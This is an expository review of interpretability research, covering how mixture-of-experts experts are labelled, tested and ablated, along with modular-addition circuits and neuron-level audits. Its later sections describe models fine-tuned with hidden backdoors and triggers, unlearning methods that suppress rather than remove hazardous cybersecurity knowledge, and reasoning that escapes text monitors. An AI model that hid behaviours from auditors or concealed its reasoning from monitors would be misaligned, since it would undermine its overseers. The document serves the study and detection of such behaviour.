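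Looking only at prompts can also give a wrong picture of an expert's role. The later layers of gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts for a difficult exam question as for an article about Wimbledon. Once the model began to answer the question, the experts it used differed more from those used for the article. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the prediction error on prompts by less than 10%, but raised it much more when the texts included answers. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that these layers were preparing the opening words of the reply, which are nearly the same for every prompt.

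The geometric account helps explain the conflicting reports. A hidden state can reflect the current word, its context, the language, the format and the likely next word, and the router can respond to any of these. Which one dominates will depend on the layer, the model and the texts that researchers compare. But the bound doesn't explain why the model gives two tokens similar hidden states.

Routing also doesn't show what the experts do with their tokens. Two experts could receive different domains but make the same change to both, so swapping them would barely affect the model's output. Or an expert could receive nearly every medical token but only help predict whether the next word should be plural.

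## Reading an expert's role from what it writes

Routing counts show which tokens an expert receives, but a selected expert may still write almost nothing. To find where an expert writes most, Herbst and colleagues measure the size of its addition to the residual stream at each token:

contribution = gᵢ(x) × |Eᵢ(x)|

Here gᵢ(x) is the router's weight for expert i at token x, and |Eᵢ(x)| is the length of the expert's output vector.

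The size of an expert's output doesn't measure how much the expert matters, because experts' outputs can cancel. If one expert adds (3, 0) and another adds (−3, 0), each output has length 3, but their sum is zero.

### Labels from the largest contributions

Herbst and colleagues use this score to choose the passages from which a language model labels each expert:

1. Take one random 32-token passage from each of many documents, about two million tokens in all. Score each passage by the expert's largest contribution at any token in it, and keep the top 40.
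2. Show 20 of these to a language model. It sees which tokens the router sent to the expert. For up to five tokens with the largest contributions, it also sees the three words that the expert promotes most, according to the logit lens.
3. Have the model write a one-sentence label of 3 to 12 words.
4. Give the label to a scorer model, along with 10 more of the top 40 passages and 10 passages in which other experts in the layer were active. The scorer decides which passages fit the label.

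Almost 1,100 experts in OLMoE-1B-7B, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B were labelled. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, and labels for Qwen3 experts often scored above 0.9. The labels described four roles.

| Role | Example | Where it is active | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphological (building words) | OLMoE layer 1, expert 57 | "amine" in "glutamine" | Word pieces that continue chemical terms |
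| Syntactic (continuing a construction) | ERNIE layer 15, expert 0 | "and" in "boots and the like" | "like", "alike" |
| Semantic (subject knowledge) | OLMoE layer 4, expert 3 | Legal and patent documents | "patents", "inventor" |
| Operational (keeping the format valid) | OLMoE layer 15, expert 17 | Symbols inside LaTeX formulas | Closing brackets |

Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are "fine-grained task experts" rather than specialists in broad domains or single tokens. The LaTeX expert fits this description well because it does a much narrower job within one domain. Other experts have narrow subjects, such as the rules of role-playing games or the administrative geography of Iran. The patent expert fits less well because it promotes patent vocabulary in patent documents, which is roughly what people mean by a domain specialist.

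A second measure supports the conclusion without using labels. It sorts the vocabulary into k clusters of tokens with similar unembedding vectors, then compares the clusters an expert promotes with the average for its layer:

score = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

P is a cluster's share of the tokens the expert promotes, and Q is that cluster's average share in the layer. The score is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For the LaTeX expert, the score rises from 0.05 with 10 clusters to 0.35 with 5,000. For the tokens the router sends to this expert, the scores are only 0.01 and 0.07. So the expert receives a fairly ordinary mix of tokens but promotes an unusual one, which routing counts alone could not show.

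Experts in OLMoE's late layers generally score much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10, and Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that experts don't specialise in broad domains. Their example clusters make this conclusion doubtful. One of the 10 clusters consists of word stems such as "analys" and "synth", while recognisable subjects such as economics appear among the examples for 1,000 clusters. An expert that specialises in medicine could score low with 10 clusters because none of them is about medicine.

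They also interpret a score of 0.4 as a strong bias towards a narrow set of tokens. But an expert would score about 0.4 if it promoted only tokens that make up 40% of what its layer usually promotes, and that is not a narrow set. It would get the same score if it promoted a few otherwise rare tokens 60% of the time and matched the layer's average for the rest.

### Why one model gets 0.8 in one test and 0.3 in another

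The RouterInterp descriptions by Lasy and colleagues scored 0.60 on OLMoE. This is lower than the score of the labels above, but the two tests differ in several ways. The labelling method of Herbst and colleagues scored only 0.31 on OLMoE and 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b when Lasy and colleagues applied their own test to it.

| | Herbst and colleagues | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Positive passages | 10 from the expert's 40 largest contributions | 15 with any token sent to the expert |
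| Negative passages | 10 in which other experts in the layer were active | 85 in which the router never picked the expert |
| What counts as a match | A rough fit with the highlighted tokens | A fit in context with a specific pattern |
| F1 for answering "yes" every time | 0.67 | 0.26 |

The proportion of positive passages alone makes a large difference to F1. Suppose a scorer accepts 80% of the positive passages and wrongly accepts 20% of the negative ones. Its F1 is 0.80 with 10 positives and 10 negatives, but 0.55 with 15 positives and 85 negatives.

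Testing only the largest contributions can raise the score much more, for the same reason that the invented chess neuron passed its detection test. Suppose all of an expert's largest contributions occur in LaTeX passages, but LaTeX makes up only a tenth of the passages in which the expert is active. If the scorer applies the label "closes LaTeX brackets" perfectly, the F1 is 1 when the test includes only the largest contributions. When the test covers all the passages in which the expert is active, recall is about 10% and the F1 is about 0.18.

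The second test suits RouterInterp because its descriptions are meant to explain the router's choices, whereas the labels are meant to explain large contributions. A fairer comparison would test both kinds of description on both samples and report the results separately for small, medium and large contributions.

Some labels fail even on an expert's largest contributions. In 11 of the 20 passages shown to the labelling model, one OLMoE expert was active on the "i" before "e" in "i.e.", and the model described the expert as completing common abbreviations. In the other passages, the expert was active on text such as the "j" before "ungle" and the drive letter in a file path. The label had perfect precision but 30% recall. In the test by Lasy and colleagues, 19% of the labels for OLMoE were so narrow that they scored zero.

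A label can also score well yet give the wrong reason for an expert's activity. The method gave expert 60 in OLMoE's layer 9 a label that scored 0.88, which said the expert responds to names "from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African". On closer inspection, Herbst and colleagues concluded that the expert detects word fragments such as "iy" and "uru". These fragments are common in such names, but the expert also responds to "uru" in "GuruFocus", a financial website.

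### Does the expert push towards the expected word?

Herbst and colleagues used direct logit attribution to connect labels to predictions. The method applies the model's final normalisation, with its divisor held fixed, to the vector an expert adds, then takes the dot product of the result with a word's unembedding vector. For example, if the expert adds (1, 2) and the divisor is 2, the normalised vector is (0.5, 1). If the unembedding vector for "room" is (2, 1), the expert adds 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2 to the score of "room".

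To test the labels, researchers picked 30 experts at random from three layers of OLMoE and had a language model write 20 test cases from each expert's label. Each test case has a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word that the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". In most cases, the labelled expert was among the layer's eight largest contributors to the target. On prompts written for other experts, the router skipped the labelled expert 80% of the time.

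The top-eight result is weaker than it looks. OLMoE runs eight experts on each token and the other 56 contribute zero, so any expert the router picks ranks in the top eight if its contribution is positive. The 80% figure isn't unusual, since with even routing the router would skip a given expert 87.5% of the time. Ranking first is much better evidence, because the expert must then contribute more than the other seven that ran.

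The test cases also come from the labels, so they can't reveal what a label leaves out. The prompts for the "non-Western names" expert mention Tokyo, Narendra Modi and Dhaka. An expert that detects fragments of such names could pass these tests without GuruFocus ever coming up.

Herbst and colleagues call this causal attribution, but they didn't remove any expert. Direct attribution also leaves out what later layers do with an expert's output. This matters most for their experts in layer 4, because most of the network comes after that layer.

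### Domain neurons inside mixed experts

An expert's output is a sum over its neurons, and the neurons that supply most of it can vary from text to text. Zhou and colleagues therefore used their importance score, described earlier, to list the top neurons in every layer for each domain. Two samples from the same domain shared far more of their listed neurons than two samples from different domains did.

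Similar routing could produce part of this agreement, because two medical texts will tend to use the same experts. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated the overlap they would expect if each expert supplied the same number of neurons but its neurons were chosen at random. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the expected overlap was 38% and the real overlap was 66%, so the samples share particular neurons within experts as well as the experts themselves.

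Different domains also use different neurons within the same expert. On average, two domains' lists in Qwen3 share 16% of their neurons. They would share 29% if each expert's neurons kept the same order of importance in every domain.

The lists are nevertheless concentrated in certain experts. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues took the neurons that appear on only one domain's list and compared each expert with its layer:

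enrichment = (domain's share of these neurons in the expert) / (domain's share of them in the layer)

If medicine accounts for 10 of an expert's 30 such neurons but only 100 of the layer's 900, the enrichment is 3. Depending on the model, 13–23% of a layer's experts were significantly enriched for a given domain, and they held 66–83% of the neurons found only on that domain's list. But those neurons made up only 28–40% of the domain's full list, because most of its important neurons were also important for at least one other domain.

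This could reconcile the rival accounts of experts. An expert might have one group of neurons for drug names, a second for C++ code, a third for closing brackets and a fourth for common words. The router might pick it somewhat more often for medical text, which would support the domain account. The features that predict when the router picks it would look unrelated, as Lasy and colleagues found. If the bracket neurons wrote the longest vectors, the expert's label would be about brackets. The common-word neurons would make its routing depend partly on the token. In OLMoE, the overlap between domains rose from 24% to 48% when Zhou and colleagues counted only token types that occur in every domain, so common tokens account for some of the sharing.

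The imagined expert fits these results, but the overlap figures don't show that real experts are built this way. A direct test would check whether separate neurons respond to C++ instructions and to spices in the expert that Lasy and colleagues found for both.

### Removing a domain's neurons

Zhou and colleagues also ran the ablation described earlier for code and mathematics on other domains, with separate lists for ordinary text and multiple-choice questions. The table gives scores for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

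| Task | Original | Random 10% removed | Top 10% on ordinary text removed | Top 10% on multiple-choice text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval) | 96.3 | 95.7 | 0.0 | – |
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 96.7 | 95.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Chinese exams (CMMLU) | 85.2 | 83.9 | 76.1 | 46.6 |
| Medical research (PubMedQA) | 76.4 | 76.4 | 63.4 | 38.4 |
| Choosing an ending (HellaSwag) | 83.5 | 81.9 | 77.8 | 70.7 |

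Removing these neurons clearly harms the model more than removing random ones. Format also affects the model's behaviour, not just the overlap between lists. Removing the neurons for ordinary Chinese text lowers Chinese exam scores by 9 points, while removing those for Chinese multiple-choice questions lowers them by 39. If the lists had come only from exam questions, "Chinese neurons" would have been a poor name for them. Content still matters, since in five of the six models the lists for the two formats of medical text overlapped by 41–52%, more than any other pair.

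However, Zhou and colleagues tested each damaged model only on tasks from the matching domain. They also didn't exclude neurons that are important for other domains from each list. Removing the "maths" neurons might therefore have stopped the model from writing any coherent text. Tasks that require a long answer seem especially fragile. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing a random quarter of the neurons reduced the HumanEval score to almost zero. Removing the maths neurons and testing the model on Chinese exams, for example, would show whether the damage is specific to maths.

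Accuracy alone can mislead. In Qwen1.5-MoE, removing medical neurons raised the PubMedQA score from 14.6% to as much as 46.4%. The original model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, and removing the neurons made it answer "yes" or "no" more often.

To test the opposite end of the ranking, Zhou and colleagues added up each neuron's importance over eleven domains and pruned the lowest-ranked neurons. Six models kept 91–98% of their original performance on average with 75% of their neurons left, and 61–88% with half left. The choice of texts used for ranking made a large difference. With half its neurons, Qwen3 scored 0.6% on HumanEval when the ranking used all eleven kinds of text, but 63% when it used five kinds without multiple-choice questions.

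These results don't establish that neurons are always a better unit than experts. REAP, a method that removes whole experts, kept 77% of Qwen3's performance at the 50% pruning level, compared with 61% for neuron pruning. At the 75% level on GLM-4.7-Flash, REAP and the better of two neuron-pruning rules performed almost equally. REAP did better on writing tasks and worse on multiple-choice questions, so the comparison also reflects what each method preserves.

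### Changing the router and switching experts off

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, distinguish "domain experts", which the router favours for a domain, from "driver experts", which have a large effect on the output. They score domain experts by

score = (1 − H) × A

where A is how often the router picks the expert in the domain, and H is the average of −p log p, with p being the expert's share of the router's weight. A low H is meant to show that the router chose the expert with confidence. But −p log p is about 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.08 when p is 0.02, so a barely used expert looks as certain as a dominant one. The formula also contains no comparison between domains, which means that an expert the router picks everywhere can score highly in all of them.

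To find driver experts, Hu and colleagues shift the router's scores by a fixed amount and measure how much the predicted probabilities change, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This intervention tests the effect of reweighting the experts, not of removing one. If two experts have equal scores, raising one score by 1 changes their weights from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.73 and 0.27. When both experts write the same vector, the output stays the same, even if the model would fail without that vector.

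They then multiplied the chosen experts' router scores by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8. On maths problems, lowering the driver experts' scores in DeepSeek-MoE cut accuracy from 84.6% to 75.8%, and lowering the domain experts' scores cut it to 81.3%. Raising either set's scores increased accuracy to 86.8%. The gains for the two sets are identical to four digits in all three models, which suggests that the sets overlap heavily or that someone copied the figures by mistake. Multiplying a negative score by 1.2 lowers it, so attempts to raise an expert's score could sometimes have lowered it. The results tables don't include randomly chosen experts, so it is hard to tell how much the effects depend on which experts were chosen.

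Switching an expert off shows its role more clearly. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), zeroing one expert on the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" reduced the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. This shows that a single expert can have a large effect on a word's probability, but one prompt can't show that the expert is specific to medicine.

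*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) looks for the experts that a model needs for a particular question and switches them off. In GLM-4.5-Air, this left the model unable to answer 69 of 381 questions in any language. A more demanding control, switching off experts found for a different question, did only slightly more damage than switching off random ones. Few of the experts needed for one question were therefore important for questions in general.

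*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) has the strictest design. It tests a model that runs 8 of 128 experts, using routing to define families of experts and fixing their expected roles before any ablation. A family passes if removing it damages its own language or ability, spares the others, and does more harm than removing the same number of random experts. One family, for Arabic, clearly passed. The other families that the router selected more often for a domain were entangled with one another, and routing share predicted neither how much a family mattered nor how selective its effect was.

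The model could also do without the experts that received the most weight overall. This contrasts with the "standing committees" in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but the models differ and that experiment lacked a systematic control with random experts. Other parts of the model may also compensate when the heavily used experts are removed, so the result doesn't show that these experts normally do nothing.

### What each method can support

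| Method | What it measures | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Routing share | How often the router picks the expert for a kind of text | The expert receives more of this text than of other text |
| Contribution score | The length of the vector the expert adds | The expert writes a lot at this token |
| Label tested on the largest contributions | Whether a description fits the expert's strongest activity | The expert mostly does this when it writes most |
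| Description tested on any routed token | Whether a description predicts the router's choice | The router tends to pick the expert in these contexts |
| Direct logit attribution | What the expert adds to a word's score, apart from effects through later layers | The expert pushes directly towards this word on this prompt |
| Neuron importance by domain | Which neurons write most on a domain's texts | Domains use partly different neurons, even within one expert |
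| Changing router scores | How sensitive the output is to the mixture of experts | The balance between these experts matters here |
| Ablation compared with random removal | The damage to the matching task | The model needs these units for the task, and perhaps for others |
| Ablation compared with random removal and tested on other tasks | The damage to the matching task and to the rest | The model needs these units for this task in particular |

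## What a list of functions leaves unexplained about learned behaviour

Even if researchers had a correct label for every neuron and expert in a model, they would still have to work out from the labels what the model will do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. The paper divides the work into splitting the network into parts, describing what the parts do and how they interact, and checking the descriptions. A list of functions does not describe how the parts interact.

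### A network that adds

The gap is easiest to see in a network small enough to explain almost completely. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer Transformer with 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 113, where counting restarts from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. After training on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, the network also got nearly all the others right.

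Most of the network's neurons have a simple label. The network places each number a on a circle, at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/113. When k = 42, adding one to a moves the point 42/113 of the way round. Nanda and colleagues found that the network used only five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and that most neurons responded to just one of them, so their labels would be "frequency 42", "frequency 14" and so on.

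These labels don't even determine whether the network adds or subtracts. Take two idealised neurons with the label "frequency 42", one of which computes cos(wa)cos(wb) and the other sin(wa)sin(wb). Two standard identities apply:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

cos(w(a − b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) + sin(wa)sin(wb)

The result depends on a + b if the output weights subtract the second activation from the first, and on a − b if they add the two. Another pair of neurons can do the same for the sine. Reversing the signs of two output vectors would therefore turn addition into subtraction without changing any of the four neurons' labels.

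The network also has to pick an answer, so it gives each candidate c a score that is roughly a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. Every cosine is 1 at the right answer, but a single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 42, an answer that is off by 35 scores 0.998, because 35 moves of 42/113 of a turn come to 13 full turns and 1/113 of another. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and this wrong one scores 1.5. The network therefore needs neurons with different labels to work together, which the individual labels don't show.

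Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm by examining the weights that connect neurons to answers. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, reproduced those weights with an error below 0.55%. The formula for the network's scores explained 95% of their variance. Replacing the scores with the formula's values lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all other frequencies slightly improved it.

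In this network, the neurons' outputs lead straight to the answer, so if each label gave the neuron's exact input and output, including signs, anyone who knew the identities could derive the algorithm. But in a deep model, a neuron's output also passes through many later neurons, and descriptions such as "Texas" are far less exact than a formula.

Networks with similar tasks and similar labels can also use different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which changing the training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition. One-layer networks without attention used every available frequency, which would be 56 for sums modulo 113, while one-layer Transformers used far fewer. The paper looks for one abstract algorithm behind these differences, but even if it is right, researchers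 still have to discover that algorithm in addition to the frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also studies how a two-layer network uses its frequencies to add, although earlier work had already established that such networks learn them.

A network can even contain a working mechanism without showing the behaviour. Nanda and colleagues' network quickly got all its training sums right, but it did badly on other sums until about 10,000 passes through the data. When they measured performance using only the five key frequencies, the general method had been improving steadily well before then. Accuracy on new sums jumped only as training removed the memorised answers that were interfering. For a while, a list of functions would have included the right frequencies even though the network still got most new sums wrong.

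### Transistors that only one game needs

Ablation brings researchers closer to behaviour, but it can also produce misleading labels. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried it on a machine that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time. After each removal, they checked whether the processor could still start three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

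Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the other 385 stopped one or two games. The transistors carry out simple operations in circuits such as full adders, which add binary digits, and they have no special connection to any game. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to report finding a "Donkey Kong transistor", meaning one whose removal stops only Donkey Kong.

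Such a transistor would pass a strict specificity check, since removing it breaks Donkey Kong but not the other two games. The label is accurate, but it doesn't help predict what will happen in a fourth game. An engineer who knew that the transistor carries a digit in an adder could predict that any program needing that carry will break. Jonas and Kording suggest that their removals would have been more meaningful if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. Tests of neuron circuits on pairs of sentences that differ only in grammar come closer to this.

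The comparison with language models is limited because a processor reads each game from memory as a program, so no transistor could be specific to one game. A language model's weights contain both general mechanisms and particular things the model has learned, so a neuron specific to one name or topic is quite possible. But finding that a neuron's removal impairs only that name or topic isn't enough to establish that the neuron is specific to it.

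### Text that nobody tested

Researchers build and test labels on some collection of text, but the behaviour that worries them most may appear on inputs they didn't think of. testingthewaters, who wants neuron descriptions tested on strange inputs, points out that users keep discovering new capabilities years after a model's training. Two especially relevant kinds of strange input are "glitch tokens", which are odd tokens or sequences that make a model behave erratically, and text that developers emphasise in training, such as system prompts and the written principles a model is meant to follow.

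testingthewaters also proposes a simple standard, which is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. Many correct labels would fail it. If a neuron labelled "Colorado" fires on a question about Denver, a reader learns nothing that the question didn't already make obvious.

Testing a label on more ordinary text doesn't show how accurate it is on unusual inputs. If a label makes no mistakes on 10,000 random passages, researchers can be 95% confident that its error rate on passages of the same kind is below about 3 in 10,000. That limit doesn't apply to jailbreak prompts designed to be unlike anything in the sample.

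Small errors also add up when a prediction depends on many neuron descriptions. Suppose a behaviour depended on 50 neurons, and each neuron's description had the 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues reported. If the errors were independent, all 50 descriptions would be right for only about 8% of passages. Many of the errors would make no difference to the output, but researchers would need to know how the neurons interact to tell which ones matter.

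### Finding planted behaviours

The strongest evidence that neuron labels help with learned behaviour comes from Shone and Dunlap. They tested detection and steering using neurons chosen by a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, without training or labelled examples. The neurons matched trained methods at steering but usually not at detecting harmful text, so a trained classifier is usually the better choice for detection when labelled examples are plentiful. Neurons are more attractive for new kinds of harm that nobody has collected examples of yet.

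Shone and Dunlap then compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original. Some models had backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely, or subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. Fine-tuning appeared to reuse functions the neurons had acquired in pre-training, so labels from the original model are useful for interpreting the fine-tuned one. If the neurons that changed most had labels about dates and food, for example, an auditor could start by testing whether the model talks about food on certain dates.

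To test this, they had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 68 LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour. Of these, 58 had a hidden behaviour, such as believing a planted falsehood or assuming the user's gender, and 10 were clean controls. The auditor received a folder for each model and no information about its training. It examined each of the 58 altered models three times with each of three sets of tools. These details come from a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) ("Anthropic exposes AI's fake forgetting").

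| Tools | Correct, out of 174 audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| Outputs, steering and neuron readings | 75% |

Of the 35 points gained, 14 came from the neuron readings and 21 from steering along directions that don't require neuron labels. The neuron readings might have added more if the auditor had received them before the steering tool.

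In one case, a model had learned to bring up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings still identified it in all three attempts.

These audits were easier than a real investigation in some ways. The researchers knew what each model had learned, and a second copy of Claude Opus 5.5 marked the answers against a description of the training. The auditor also had an original model to compare with, which made small changes easier to notice. If an unwanted behaviour arose gradually during pre-training, there might be no earlier version without it.

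A trained tool can also help auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a system that translates internal vectors into text. They report that agents using it beat baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without access to the model's training data. The two studies used different tests, so they don't show which tool is better. Neurons are easier to start with because they come with the model and need no further training.

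### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Shone and Dunlap examined models that had supposedly forgotten hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The usual test is WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. According to 凤凰网, some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the text of the four answers. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

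That result can be obtained by questioning the model differently, without examining its neurons. An earlier study by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger also recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge without examining the model's internals. They fine-tuned models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove, then tested them on other facts that couldn't be inferred from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

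Neurons do help explain how the methods hide the knowledge. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state moved some suppressed answers back to first place. Shone and Dunlap found two main mechanisms:

- Some methods work like a backdoor with cybersecurity text as its trigger, and such text disrupts the model's internal computation. The methods that look most successful on the usual test belong to this group.
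- Four others (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR) seem to leave the computation of the answer intact and suppress it near the output. They do this by strengthening neurons that are active on all text, typically by 3 to 50 times and by hundreds of times with TAR.

With two methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing one direction from the internal vectors raised the share of questions for which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. A direction combines many neurons, so this result is evidence about the model's internals but not about the labels for individual neurons.

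The restoration experiments give good evidence that knowledge remains in the models where they worked, but they can't establish that it is gone from the rest. If a model ranks the right answer low under both formats, it may have lost the fact, or the method may have kept both tests from detecting it.

### Predicting a new behaviour

The Israeli food audit is a prediction in a limited sense, since the auditor identified a response to an input it hadn't tried. But someone had planted the behaviour, and the comparison with the original model pointed to it. It would be much harder to use an ordinary model's labels to predict a behaviour that nobody had planted or observed.

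An experiment on facts comes close to the kind of test needed. In the companion study, Shone and Dunlap tested 18 facts, and for 15 of them they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model lose the fact. When they disrupted the neurons that helped it name Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model answered "Borges", another famous Latin American writer. This makes sense if the remaining neurons still promoted Latin American literature. For the result to count as a prediction, researchers would have to write down "Borges" before the experiment, using the labels of the neurons left intact. They would also have to do better than a well-read person guessing without looking at any neurons.

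Even the full explanation of how a network learned modular addition came only after training. Nanda and colleagues tracked the hidden progress towards the jump in accuracy using five key frequencies they had already found in the finished network. They explained why the jump happened, but their measures could not have forecast it for a new network whose key frequencies were still unknown.

### Showing that a behaviour is absent

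Ruling out a behaviour is harder than finding one, because a single example proves that a behaviour exists. Suppose half of all models have a hidden behaviour, and an auditor finds it 75% of the time and never reports one in a model that has none. If the auditor reports nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden behaviour falls from 50% to 20%. Repeating the audit lowers that chance less than one might expect, since the same auditor with the same tools will tend to miss the same things.

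Trying to disable a possible backdoor without identifying it isn't a reliable alternative. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by steering their activations. A direction built from six general questions from Anthropic's earlier work on detecting backdoors did no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone checking an unfamiliar model wouldn't know the trigger.

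A complete account of the model could in principle show that a behaviour is absent. For modular addition, researchers can run all 12,769 inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, so researchers would need an argument from its mechanism that covers every input. inneratom-ai counted 286,000 neurons per token in the largest Gemma 3 model. These form about 41 billion pairs, and the relevant set changes from token to token. Most pairs probably don't matter, but a proof of absence would have to justify ignoring them. It would also have to cover attention, which a list of neurons and experts leaves out.

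Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models into interpretable components and explain how these interact to produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that this has proven difficult and that the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, along with broader descriptions of how models work. One team's decision about priorities doesn't show that a complete account is impossible. It also doesn't conflict with the results of Shone and Dunlap, whose audits needed only enough information to identify one change.

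Even so, the need for internal evidence is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more of what led to an answer. The team has had more success translating internal activity into words, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.
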